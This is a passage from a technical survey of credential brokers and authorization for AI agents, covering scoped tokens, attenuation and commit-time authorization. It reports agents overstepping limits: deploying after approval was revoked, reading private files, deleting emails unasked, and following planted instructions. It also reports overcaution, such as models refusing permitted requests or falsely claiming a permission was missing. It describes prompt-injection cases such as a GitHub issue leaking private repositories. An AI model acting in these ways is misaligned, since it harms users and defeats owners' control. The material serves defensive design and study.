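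His advice on stopping agents from bypassing the broker further weakens the case for tokens. He recommends firewall rules that stop agents from contacting the services behind the broker directly, but an agent with an issued token has to contact them directly. He also suggests a program that intercepts outgoing traffic and checks the tokens. That would solve the problem, but each request would then go through an extra stop after all.

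### Brokers in use

Several companies that host agents attach the credential to an agent's request instead of issuing the agent a token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company redesigned its hosting service for Claude. In the old design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials, so an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own settings. Anthropic considered giving Claude narrower tokens but did not want to depend on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with one, because "Claude is getting increasingly smart".

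Anthropic instead moved the credentials out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where Claude's code runs. Claude's calls to MCP tools go to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the user's credential in a vault and uses it to call the outside service.

For Git, Anthropic instead adds the repository's token to the local Git configuration while setting up the sandbox. Anthropic says this lets Claude upload and download code without handling the token. But Git can store the token in a file that other programs in the same environment can read, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it prevents this.

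Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable, a named setting that a program can read. For these programs, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes putting a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox. When a request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key. Customers can limit the replacement to particular sites, so an agent tricked into sending its key elsewhere sends only the placeholder.

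Customers can also limit the replacement to a request's headers, where most services look for a key. The body of a request often contains text the agent is working on. If an injected instruction made the agent copy its placeholder into a shared document, a replacement in the body would put the real key in that document. By default, Anthropic makes the replacement in both the headers and the body, which is less safe.

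Some programs can't use placeholders. A program that calculates a signature from its key will produce an invalid signature if it has only the placeholder. If a program exchanges its key for a session token, the real token enters the sandbox. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a broker that customers can program. Web traffic from the sandbox goes through a small program called an outbound Worker, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The Worker can add a key to a request, record the request or refuse it. To let the Worker read encrypted traffic, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which the sandbox trusts. Cloudflare says the Worker adds very little delay because it runs on the same machine, so Hartman's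 objection about the extra stop matters less here.

In one of Cloudflare's examples, the agent downloads the software it needs and then loses web access. In another, the Worker blocks everything except GET requests, which normally only read data. But in the basic example of attaching a key, the Worker adds the key to every request to a given site. Customers who copy this example without adding rules hide the key from the agent but still let the agent use all of the key's permissions.

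LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, offers a similar proxy, which Loganathan (2026) describes in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes an approach closer to Hartman's. In HashiCorp's version, the agent logs in to the vault with an OAuth token that describes in detail the access it is requesting.

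### When the service offers only broad scopes

A broker that issues tokens can't make them narrower than the service allows. Xero, an accounting service, used to cover a wide range of records with one scope, `accounting.transactions`. A customer complained on its feedback site, in the request *Create more granular accounting scopes*, that they couldn't let an application edit sales invoices without also giving it access to every bank transaction.

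Xero has since introduced narrower scopes. Apideck's *Xero Scopes* reports that applications created since 2 March 2026 have to use them, and older ones have until September 2027 to switch. But the new `accounting.invoices` scope still covers credit notes, purchase orders and quotes as well as invoices. If the wholesaler used Xero, the broker could approve a change to invoice 1047 only by issuing a token that also worked for all the wholesaler's other invoices and purchase orders.

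This also undermines human approval. The clerk might approve a request to change one quantity on one invoice, while the agent receives permission to do far more. The approval screen should therefore show the token's scope as well as the agent's proposed action.

Switching to narrower scopes can also leave the old permission in place. Xero's *Granular Scopes* warns that scopes are additive, so when an existing customer approves an application again, the application has both the broad scope and the new one. A developer who has updated the application might wrongly assume that its tokens are now narrow.

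QuickBooks, another accounting service, has a single scope that covers invoices, customers and the general ledger, according to Apideck's *QuickBooks — Accounting API*. HubSpot, which makes software for managing customers, had scopes that combined reading and writing. Its *Update your app to granular scopes* says it began offering separate read and write scopes on 8 September 2026.

A broker that attaches the credential can inspect each request, so it can hold a Xero credential for all invoices and still allow only the change to invoice 1047. Cloudflare recommends writing rules to filter requests this way when a service's own permissions are too broad, but somebody has to understand each service's request format and keep the rules up to date.

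Even when a service offers many scopes, a task may have no single narrowest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and about 3% of the Google tasks, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and could not be reduced, yet each allowed something the other did not. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures don't show how often working agents face such a choice.

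Permissions that are sufficient for the same task can differ greatly in how much else they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one sufficient set of permissions allows 6 operations and another allows 265. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent could have either a permission that allows 286 operations, many of which change data, or a "read-only" permission that allows 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about damage or leaks.

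Xu also asked six leading models to choose the permission that gave the least extra authority. They avoided needlessly large permissions in 99% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one that allowed the fewest operations in only 74%. In CB4A the agent proposes a scope, and the policy decision point can narrow it. Xu's results suggest that it should do so routinely, using preferences the wholesaler has set in advance.

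### When the agent misuses a permitted action

An agent can do harm with a key even if a broker keeps the key secret. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which someone planted instructions in an issue, a public comment thread on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent that read the issue fetched the contents of the user's private repositories and published them. Its token covered every repository the user could access. Hiding the token would not have stopped the attack, because the agent only needed to use it. GitHub can issue tokens for selected repositories, so a broker could have prevented the agent from reading the private ones by giving it a token for only the public repository.

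Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, reach a similar conclusion about a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. The broker kept its keys hidden in all 16 of their checks, but they judged that some risks remained high. On a scale up to 25, they estimate that the broker lowers the risk from a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk from a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the company's own judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound because hiding a key doesn't narrow its permissions.

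*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that offers the agent a narrow set of actions and carries them out itself. The wholesaler's agent might get a single action that lets it choose only the number of chairs on invoice 1047. An email with injected instructions could then no longer make the agent change a bank account or edit another customer's invoice. It could still make the agent enter two chairs instead of ten, which the broker could catch only by comparing the number with the wholesaler's delivery records.

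### Ways around the broker

A broker gives little protection if the agent can find another key, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. Hartman would therefore keep real credentials only in the vault, have the network block direct access to the services, and compare each service's log with the broker's to find requests the broker never approved. He admits that agents could still bypass the broker on shared development machines that lack isolation.

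The network controls matter because a hijacked agent may not send its traffic through the broker. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes the company's own broker, which relies on a setting to direct programs' traffic through it. A program can ignore that setting and bypass the broker unless a firewall blocks the other routes. Cloudflare intercepts traffic outside the sandbox, so it doesn't depend on the agent's software following a setting.

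Hartman also suggests planting canary credentials, which are fake keys that no legitimate task needs. If anyone tries to use one, the broker revokes the agent's other credentials, isolates its sessions and alerts the security team. A canary on the PocketOS programmer's machine could have exposed the agent's search for a key, but only if the agent had tried the fake key before the real one.

If the broker fails and stops all work, staff may be tempted to get around it by giving an agent a permanent key as a temporary fix. To prevent this, Hartman includes a break-glass procedure like those used in hospitals, which lets two people together bypass the policy checks for 30 minutes by default. The broker logs the bypass, and the organisation must review it afterwards.

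### The broker as a target

A broker gathers in one place keys that were previously scattered across many files. Hartman supports his broker design by citing the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI providers and that holds their keys for those providers. Attackers put a credential stealer into published versions of LiteLLM, and Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. But the attack equally shows what could happen to a broker, because LiteLLM also stood between programs and outside services and held the keys for both.

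Hartman proposes that the delivery point fetch each credential only when needed and erase it from memory immediately after use. He accepts that the credential is still exposed briefly. A broker that attaches credentials to requests has to use them every time, so it probably exposes them more often.

Infisical recommends running the broker on a different machine from the agent, since a flaw in a shared operating system could let the agent reach the keys. It also warns against making the broker accessible from the internet, where strangers could send requests through it and the broker would add the credentials. The owner can also limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping the stored credentials narrow. If the wholesaler's vault holds a credential that only allows editing invoices, an attacker who steals it cannot use it to pay refunds.

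## Limits enforced by a broker compared with limits stated in the prompt

Jason Lemkin stated his code freeze on Replit only in messages to the model, and the agent could still write to the database. A broker configured to enforce the freeze would have blocked the write regardless of the model's output. Two studies from 2026 test these approaches separately. One tests a broker against agents that an attacker fully controls, while the other tests whether models that are told which actions are permitted refuse the rest themselves.

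### Assuming an attacker controls the model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) evaluate a system by assuming that an attack on the model has succeeded and the attacker chooses every word it produces. The system passes only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, no other program can use a stolen credential, and investigators can trace what the agent did. They do trust the broker and the software that identifies the program making a request.

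They consider four threats. Planted text can turn an agent into a confused deputy, which uses a legitimate permission for the attacker. Planted text can also lead it to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need. A thief can copy a token and use it from another machine. An attacker can take over a sub-agent, which does part of another agent's work, and exploit any authority it holds beyond what that part requires.

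Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats. The most important is that software outside the model must decide what the agent may do. If the model makes that decision, an attacker who controls the model can approve anything.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Dantuluri and Sundi compared these requirements with the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, and with MCP's authorisation rules. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and found that it allowed tool calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. The three toolkits met none of the eight requirements, and MCP did somewhat better. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so developers who use them have to add the checks themselves.

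| Requirement | Do MCP's rules meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person who granted it | Partly |
| Passing a permission on can narrow it but never widen it | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revoking a permission takes effect promptly wherever software checks it | Partly |
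| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to the people and agents behind it | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

These ratings are rough. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and logging in a second table, which compares it with other standards. Both tables list MCP as having no way to narrow a permission each time one agent passes it to another.

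MCP ties each token to one server, so a thief cannot use a stolen calendar-server token at an accounting server. But many working servers don't use MCP's authorisation rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, and more than 40% of them offered tools without authentication.

A separate audit supports their finding on LangGraph. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the code of LangGraph and its sister project LangChain, as well as LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. A tool for changing a payout account would therefore accept any account number in the right format. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock shop, where LangChain carried out a fixed model output that redirected payouts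 to an attacker's account.

### Giving a sub-agent less authority

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk authorises an agent to read the delivery note for invoice 1047, edit that invoice and email the customer. The agent asks a sub-agent to find out how many chairs arrived. In the common practice that Dantuluri and Sundi describe, the agent passes its own bearer token to the sub-agent. A line of text planted in the delivery note could then make the sub-agent edit the invoice or email the customer.

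The parent agent asks the broker to exchange its token for a new one. The broker checks that it issued the old token to the parent and that the parent is not asking for more access than it has. It then issues a short-lived token that only the sub-agent can use, and only to read the delivery note. Every tool call goes through the broker, which makes the usual checks on the token and confirms which program is presenting it. If the sub-agent tries to edit the invoice or exchange its token for a broader one, the broker refuses. Revoking the parent's token also disables the sub-agent's.

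Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, express attenuation as a formula. In their system, a token covers one action *a* on one resource *r*, for at most *b* calls, until time *e*, and agents can pass it down at most *d* more levels. A token derived from it is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where the marked letters are the new token's values. An agent with five calls and two levels left could give a sub-agent three calls and one level. The sub-agent could pass the permission on once more, and there it would stop.

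*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that limits what each sub-agent may do. CapScope keeps this limit in the host software instead of in a token that the sub-agent would hold and could leak.

Attenuation stops a sub-agent from getting more authority than its parent has, but the parent can still grant too much. Under Dantuluri and Sundi's rules, a parent could pass on every permission it has.

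### What the broker tests measured

Dantuluri and Sundi first simulated a typical system, in which all the agents share one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded in that system but failed with the broker in place.

They then attacked the broker's design in 11 ways, such as removing a restriction from a token, using an expired token, and passing on another agent's token. All 11 attacks failed. The broker also rejected all of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This test mainly rules out a gross programming error, because the broker signs its tokens with a secret key and a random guess at such a signature almost never succeeds.

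To measure how much damage a hijacked sub-agent could do, one study generated 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

That average depends entirely on the permissions Dantuluri and Sundi chose to grant. The sub-agent could perform exactly the actions its token allowed, so if they had granted 40 actions each time, the average would have been 40. They say that the size of the reduction is not the main result. It matters more that the number doesn't grow with the environment. The wholesaler could connect fifty more services without giving the sub-agent that reads delivery notes any new powers.

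The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to respond. But this was measured on a laptop, and 2.6 microseconds is too short to include a trip across a network. A broker on a separate machine, as Infisical recommends, would take longer.

As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, one further attack succeeded: the broker accepts an attacker who can present both the sub-agent's token and its identity. Tying tokens to programs is therefore only as secure as the software that identifies the programs. It also doesn't protect against planted text, because a hijacked agent still runs under its own identity.

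These tests used no live model and no real services, so they don't show whether agents can do useful work with such narrow tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi are affiliated with VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles. They tested a separate program of about 160 lines, which they haven't released, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

### Misuse of a permission the agent needs

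Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker "blocks" the confused deputy, but it does so only if the attacker wants something that the token doesn't permit. A broker that checks the tool and the resource cannot determine the purpose of a call. Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to update a supplier's bank details, and a forged email gives the agent a false account number. The token permits the update, so the broker allows it.

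Checking the values in each call can prevent some of this. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, blocked the redirected payout because the attacker's account was not on a list of verified accounts. This works only if people supply the list and the model cannot influence it. The final version stopped all 48 prepared attacks. An earlier version had let through a payment because its check on the maximum amount didn't catch the value "NaN" ("not a number").

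Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, tracks where a value came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, the system refuses the call. If the recipient also appears in the user's instructions, the call can go ahead. They tested it with live models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33% to zero. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, by 7.2 percentage points.

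With the older GPT-4o, about 5% of attacks still succeeded. Some aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, which involves no tool call. Others used values that the rules didn't cover or that came from a source nobody had labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote these rules by hand for the benchmark's own tools and tasks. A company would have to write rules for its own tools and tasks, and would probably leave gaps too.

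*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared defences in the prompt with external checks on the same 13 tasks. One of the models tested, the small Qwen2.5-7B, attempted the attacker's action in 86% of runs without a defence. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 55%. With the strictest external check, the model still attempted the action in 84% of runs but succeeded in only 8%.

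All of those successful attacks came from a single task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. Stricter checks on the tool, file or recipient would not have helped, because the user had asked for a status report. The same problem arises when an attacker gets a phishing link into an email that the agent is allowed to send.

One defence inside the model did even better in this test. When Aljumaily and colleagues marked the untrusted text and had the model screen it for planted instructions, no attack on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. But on a smaller Qwen model, 10% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1% under the strictest external check. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who can try many wordings is more likely to get past a model than past a rule about which account may receive money.

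The quality of an external check also matters. Of 33 effective variations on the attacks, a simple list of allowed tools would have let through 27, and basic checks on the values would have let through 18. The strictest check, which tied permissions to the task, would have let through one.

### Telling the model what is permitted

In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how well models apply permissions when they have the necessary information. They first examined four related systems for running agents, including the open-source OpenClaw. None gives the model a reliable identity for the sender of a message or a list of what the sender may do. Apart from a few coarse checks, such as reserving some tools for the owner, these systems leave the model to decide whether a request is authorised.

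The SudoBench benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios at a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact about the sender or the permissions differs, so the model should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore fails every pair.

The pairs come in three groups of 45. In one group, an employee asks for an action that only some employees may take, such as opening a personnel file. In another, the request comes from a document written either by a colleague whose identity the system has verified or by an outsider. In one pair from this group, a memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a senior manager. In the last group, the author is always a verified colleague, but the session's permissions may or may not cover the action.

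Siu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with four versions of the prompt. The plain version didn't mention permissions. The others added a label showing each document's author and whether the system had verified that author, a list of permitted actions, or both. Each added part came with an instruction to refuse unverified or unlisted requests. The models could call eight simulated tools, such as one for sending email, and had at most five turns.

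| What the model received | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests not completed | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission information | 59.9% | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 45.6% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| List of permitted actions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Labels and list | 14.4% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| Labels, list and a perfect external check | 0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

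With both the labels and the list, the models still carried out 195 of 1,350 forbidden requests, or about one in seven, down from 808 with the plain prompt. Stating limits in the prompt therefore prevented about three quarters of the wrongful actions.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Even with all the information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of forbidden requests. GPT-5.4 refused nearly all of them but completed only a third of the permitted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, getting both halves right in 64% of pairs.

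Siu and colleagues calculated the last row of the table by taking the results for labels and list and assuming that every forbidden call had been blocked. A real broker could block these calls in two of the groups by looking up the permissions. In the group where the document's author changes, it would also have to identify which text had prompted the call, as AgentCap is meant to do.

### Permitted requests that models don't complete

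An external check can only block calls, so it cannot help when a model fails to make a call that it should. With every version of the prompt, more than a third of permitted requests failed. Siu and colleagues had another model classify 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model had refused because the material, such as personnel data, seemed sensitive. In another 12%, it had wrongly claimed that a permission was missing. The rest had other or unclear causes.

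Some of these failures weren't wrongful refusals. With labels and list, 15% of the failures ended at the five-turn limit, and some followed an attempt to read a file that the simulation didn't contain. Excluding the runs that reached the limit raises the share of permitted requests that the models completed from 63% to 67%.

Sometimes a model reported completing a forbidden action but had never called the tool, and SudoBench counted this as a correct refusal. But when the prompt included the information that determined the correct response, about 90% of refusals cited it.

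A list of permissions is still useful when a broker enforces the limits, because it can lead a cautious model to complete more permitted requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32% of permitted requests with the plain prompt and 60% with the labels and the list. Completion rates for most other models changed little.

An attacker can also forge a permission stated in text. Siu and colleagues put false source labels or false permissions into documents. The models had been instructed to ignore such claims, but they followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions, while six of the ten models never accepted a forgery. Each model faced only 15 attempts at each kind of forgery, so those six could still have a real failure rate of up to 18%. This attack doesn't work on a broker that keeps its own record of permissions, because the broker doesn't use the document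 to check them.

Siu and colleagues repeated the main test with 45 pairs set in a hospital. The information again helped, but the models still failed many permitted requests. The exact rates differed between the two settings, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would err in a real company.

### Limits implied by ordinary instructions

People rarely give an agent a formal list of permissions. They describe a task and expect the agent to understand what the task doesn't include. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents going too far. Their sandbox deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. The four models they tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in SudoBench.

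The agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a figure from its workspace, and it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

Most of the tasks involved no attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared planted malicious instructions with ordinary pressures that might lead an agent to exceed its instructions. Agents did so in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures. A defence that only looks for planted text would miss the violations that occur under ordinary pressures, which were more common in these runs.

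Credentials can enforce some of these unstated limits. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes several itself. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented this. But an agent asked to delete only advertisements needs permission to delete emails, so a broker would have to recognise advertisements to enforce the limit.

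In such cases, the agent can ask the user before it acts. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since a model that asks may be more careful anyway. The simulated user also rejected every unauthorised proposal, but a busy clerk might approve one without reading it.

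## Approvals withdrawn before the agent acts

A clerk may carefully review and approve an action, then change her mind before the agent carries it out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts with a simple case in which someone approves the deployment of new software and then revokes the approval. Nothing else changes, including the code and its destination. The agent still deploys the software, and the deployment succeeds because nothing checks the approval again.

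### Seventeen flaws in agent software

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (company notices about fixed flaws) to show that approvals fail in real products. In each, an agent product did something that the user's approval or the owner's policy did not cover. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In 12 of the 17, the software did more than the user had approved, without anything having to change between the approval and the action. Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments, the extra text that determines what a command does. OpenClaw reused an approval for a command in one folder when the agent ran the same command in another. Claude Code could install plugin code that differed from the exact version the user had approved.

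In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts had changed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes one such case in Cursor. After a user accepted a harmless entry for an MCP server in a shared project, an attacker who could edit the project could replace the entry with a malicious command, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw.

The remaining four were in OpenClaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval to run a script and then rewrite it before it ran. In two similar cases, the approved command stayed the same, but a change on the computer made it run a different program or work in a different folder. In the last case, which is closest to the revoked deployment, OpenClaw queued actions for other machines and did not recheck them on delivery, so an action could go ahead after the owner had tightened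 the rules (GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564*, 2026).

These advisories suggest that timing is the smaller part of the problem, though they don't show how often approvals fail, especially since most concern one product. In the 12 cases without a change, rechecking that the approval was still valid would not have helped. The software also had to compare the approval with the exact action.

### Commit-time authorization

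Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule, commit-time authorization, that covers both kinds of failure. A service may make a change only if the evidence for it still authorises that exact change at the commit point. He distinguishes five kinds of evidence, shown here for the correction to invoice 1047.

| Evidence | What must be true at the commit point | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone's approval is still in force | The clerk has not withdrawn her approval |
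| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Nobody has edited the invoice since she saw it |
| Dependency | Required earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has finished counting the chairs |
| Binding | The action is the one approved | The edit changes invoice 1047 to ten chairs |
| Eligibility | The work that produced the action is still live | Nobody has cancelled the task |

The owner writes a policy that lists which kinds of claim each type of action needs, always including a grant and a binding. The program responsible for each fact signs the claim about it, so the approval system signs the claim about the grant and the accounting service signs the one about the invoice's version. The agent carries these claims in a bundle but cannot alter them without invalidating the signatures.

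Let σ be the current state of the world, *c* the exact change, and *C* the set of bundles that the agent presents. Under a given policy, the condition for commit-time authorization (CTA) is

CTA(σ, *c*, *C*) ⇔ ∃ *J* ∈ *C* : Valid(σ, *c*, *J*).

At least one bundle *J* must by itself contain every claim that the policy requires. Each claim must be signed by a program trusted for that kind of fact, hold in the current state, and cover the exact change.

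A second approval can replace one that has lapsed. If two managers approve a change and one withdraws their approval, the other's complete bundle still authorises the change.

### Why the facts cannot be checked separately

The condition requires a single valid bundle because separate checks can accept a change that nobody has authorised. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent is about to update a ticket, a record of requested work. Approval 3 covers updating version 7 of the ticket. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8. Approval 4 covers updating version 8, but the owner revokes that approval.

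| Evidence presented | Is the approval in force? | Is the ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 with version 8 | No | Yes |
| Approval 3 with version 8 | Yes | Yes |

Neither original bundle is valid. But a program that checks separately for an approval in force and a current version finds both, because it takes the approval from the first bundle and the version from the second. Every claim it uses is true and properly signed, but the only approval still in force is for a change to a different version of the ticket.

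The two rules differ in the order of their quantifiers. If *k* stands for a kind of evidence, separate checks require

∀ *k* ∃ *J* ∈ *C* : claim *k* in *J* holds,

which allows a different bundle for each kind. Commit-time authorization requires

∃ *J* ∈ *C* ∀ *k* : claim *k* in *J* holds,

so one bundle has to satisfy everything.

An agent could still try to build a new bundle by combining claims from the two old ones. To prevent this, each signed claim includes its bundle's identifier, and CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's checking program, rejects any bundle whose claims have different identifiers. When he removed this check in a test, the unauthorised change went through. He found no such mixing in the 17 advisories, only in cases he had constructed, so this has so far been a less pressing problem than approvals that are too loose.

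### Checking and writing in one step

Someone can also revoke an approval between the check and the change. To close this gap, the service has to check the evidence and make the change in one indivisible step, for example by locking the record so that nothing else can alter it until the change is made.

Many web services already offer part of this through a condition called If-Match. A program sends the version of the record it last read, and the service refuses the write if the record has changed since. This catches changes to the record, but not the withdrawal of an approval stored elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this gap with separate approval and ticket services. Five models generated a total of 300 requests, and the ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, so If-Match had no change to detect.

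| Check before the write | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version, with If-Match | Change made | Change made |
| Rereading both services | Change refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

The reservation is necessary because the ticket service cannot lock a record that belongs to the approval service. After checking the bundle, the approval service issues a short-lived permission that works once, for that exact change. The ticket service checks this permission and uses it up in the same step as the write.

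A reservation that the approval service has already issued can remain usable after the approval is revoked. In one test, a reservation was issued at time 10 and the approval was revoked at time 11, but the agent could still use the reservation until it expired at time 12. If a reservation lasts τ and neither service's clock is wrong by more than ε, the approval can be out of date by at most τ + 2ε.

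Shorter reservations reduce this risk but may expire before the agent can use them. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program and its own record to change, more than 95% of changes did. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its write created a new version and made the other 15 requests out of date.

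CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler program given the same evidence. The added delay would be larger for a company that currently checks nothing, because the simpler program also used reservations. The whole process, including the write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action.

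### What models do after an approval is withdrawn

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice that an approval no longer applied and stop without being forced to. He gave five models 18 tasks that required lasting changes on simulated services. The prompt allowed the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Midway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that its conditions depended on.

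Each model faced 36 such changes with no signal, 36 with a factual notice, and 36 with a status tool it could consult. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task by making an unauthorised change when nothing blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
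| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused many requests as possible cyberattacks, so the Fable results come from a selected part of the tasks.

The first column partly reflects a lack of information. In 22 of the 36 changes without a signal, the models' tools could not reveal the change. In the other 14, rereading the record would have shown it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the action without authority in 8 cases and Sonnet in 9. Instructing a model to respect an approval is therefore not enough if the model doesn't check whether the approval still holds.

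The notice worked much better. After receiving it, three of the models made one unauthorised completion in total. Most of Qwen's failures occurred because it had sent the write together with an earlier step, before the notice could arrive. Any notice has this limit, because an owner can revoke an approval after the model has sent its last request.

The status tool helped only if the model called it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did, but Sonnet usually did not. An agent's software could fetch the status before each write and show it to the model, so the model would not have to call the tool.

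In a more artificial test, a model saw an explicit record that a required fact had become invalid and had to either commit the change or abort, without being able to check anything again. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid changes, GPT-5.6 Sol committed four, and Gemma and Sonnet committed none. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 valid changes, and Sonnet aborted 32. The first version of the paper emphasised that only 55 of 270 runs ended in an authorised completion. Those were Qwen's results, and four fifths of the runs included a deliberate change to the evidence, so they are a poor guide to newer models or ordinary use.

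Ordinary benchmarks can miss such failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. When he revoked it just before the first change to the database, every model except Qwen made the change anyway in all three of its runs. The benchmark gave these runs full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

### Tests with OpenHands and LangChain

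OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. Santos-Grueiro had it fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and publish the result through a release service. In some runs, the service revoked the production approval after the agent had read it. The release instructions named a status command and told the agent that if it lost production approval, it should publish to staging, which had its own approval.

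With ordinary publication, the service checked that the code and its destination were consistent but did not check the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs after the approval was withdrawn. The published code passed its tests, so nothing about the code would have alerted anyone. With protected publication, the service checked the approval in the same step as the update. It allowed all 12 valid production releases and none after the approval was withdrawn.

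None of the three models used the status command before first trying to publish. After their attempts at protected publication were refused, they published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs with a silent revocation and stopped in the other. A refusal can therefore also lead an agent to look for a permitted alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even in runs without a revocation, so their results provide little evidence of how they respond to one.

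The LangChain test used the toolkit's own feature for getting a person's approval. It matches each approval to a waiting tool call but does not recheck the outside state when the tool runs. This feature let through all 14 attempted writes in 12 scripted cases and one control, and eight of those writes were unauthorised. With CommitGate added, the software and the ticket service refused every unauthorised write and allowed every write that had a current, exact approval.

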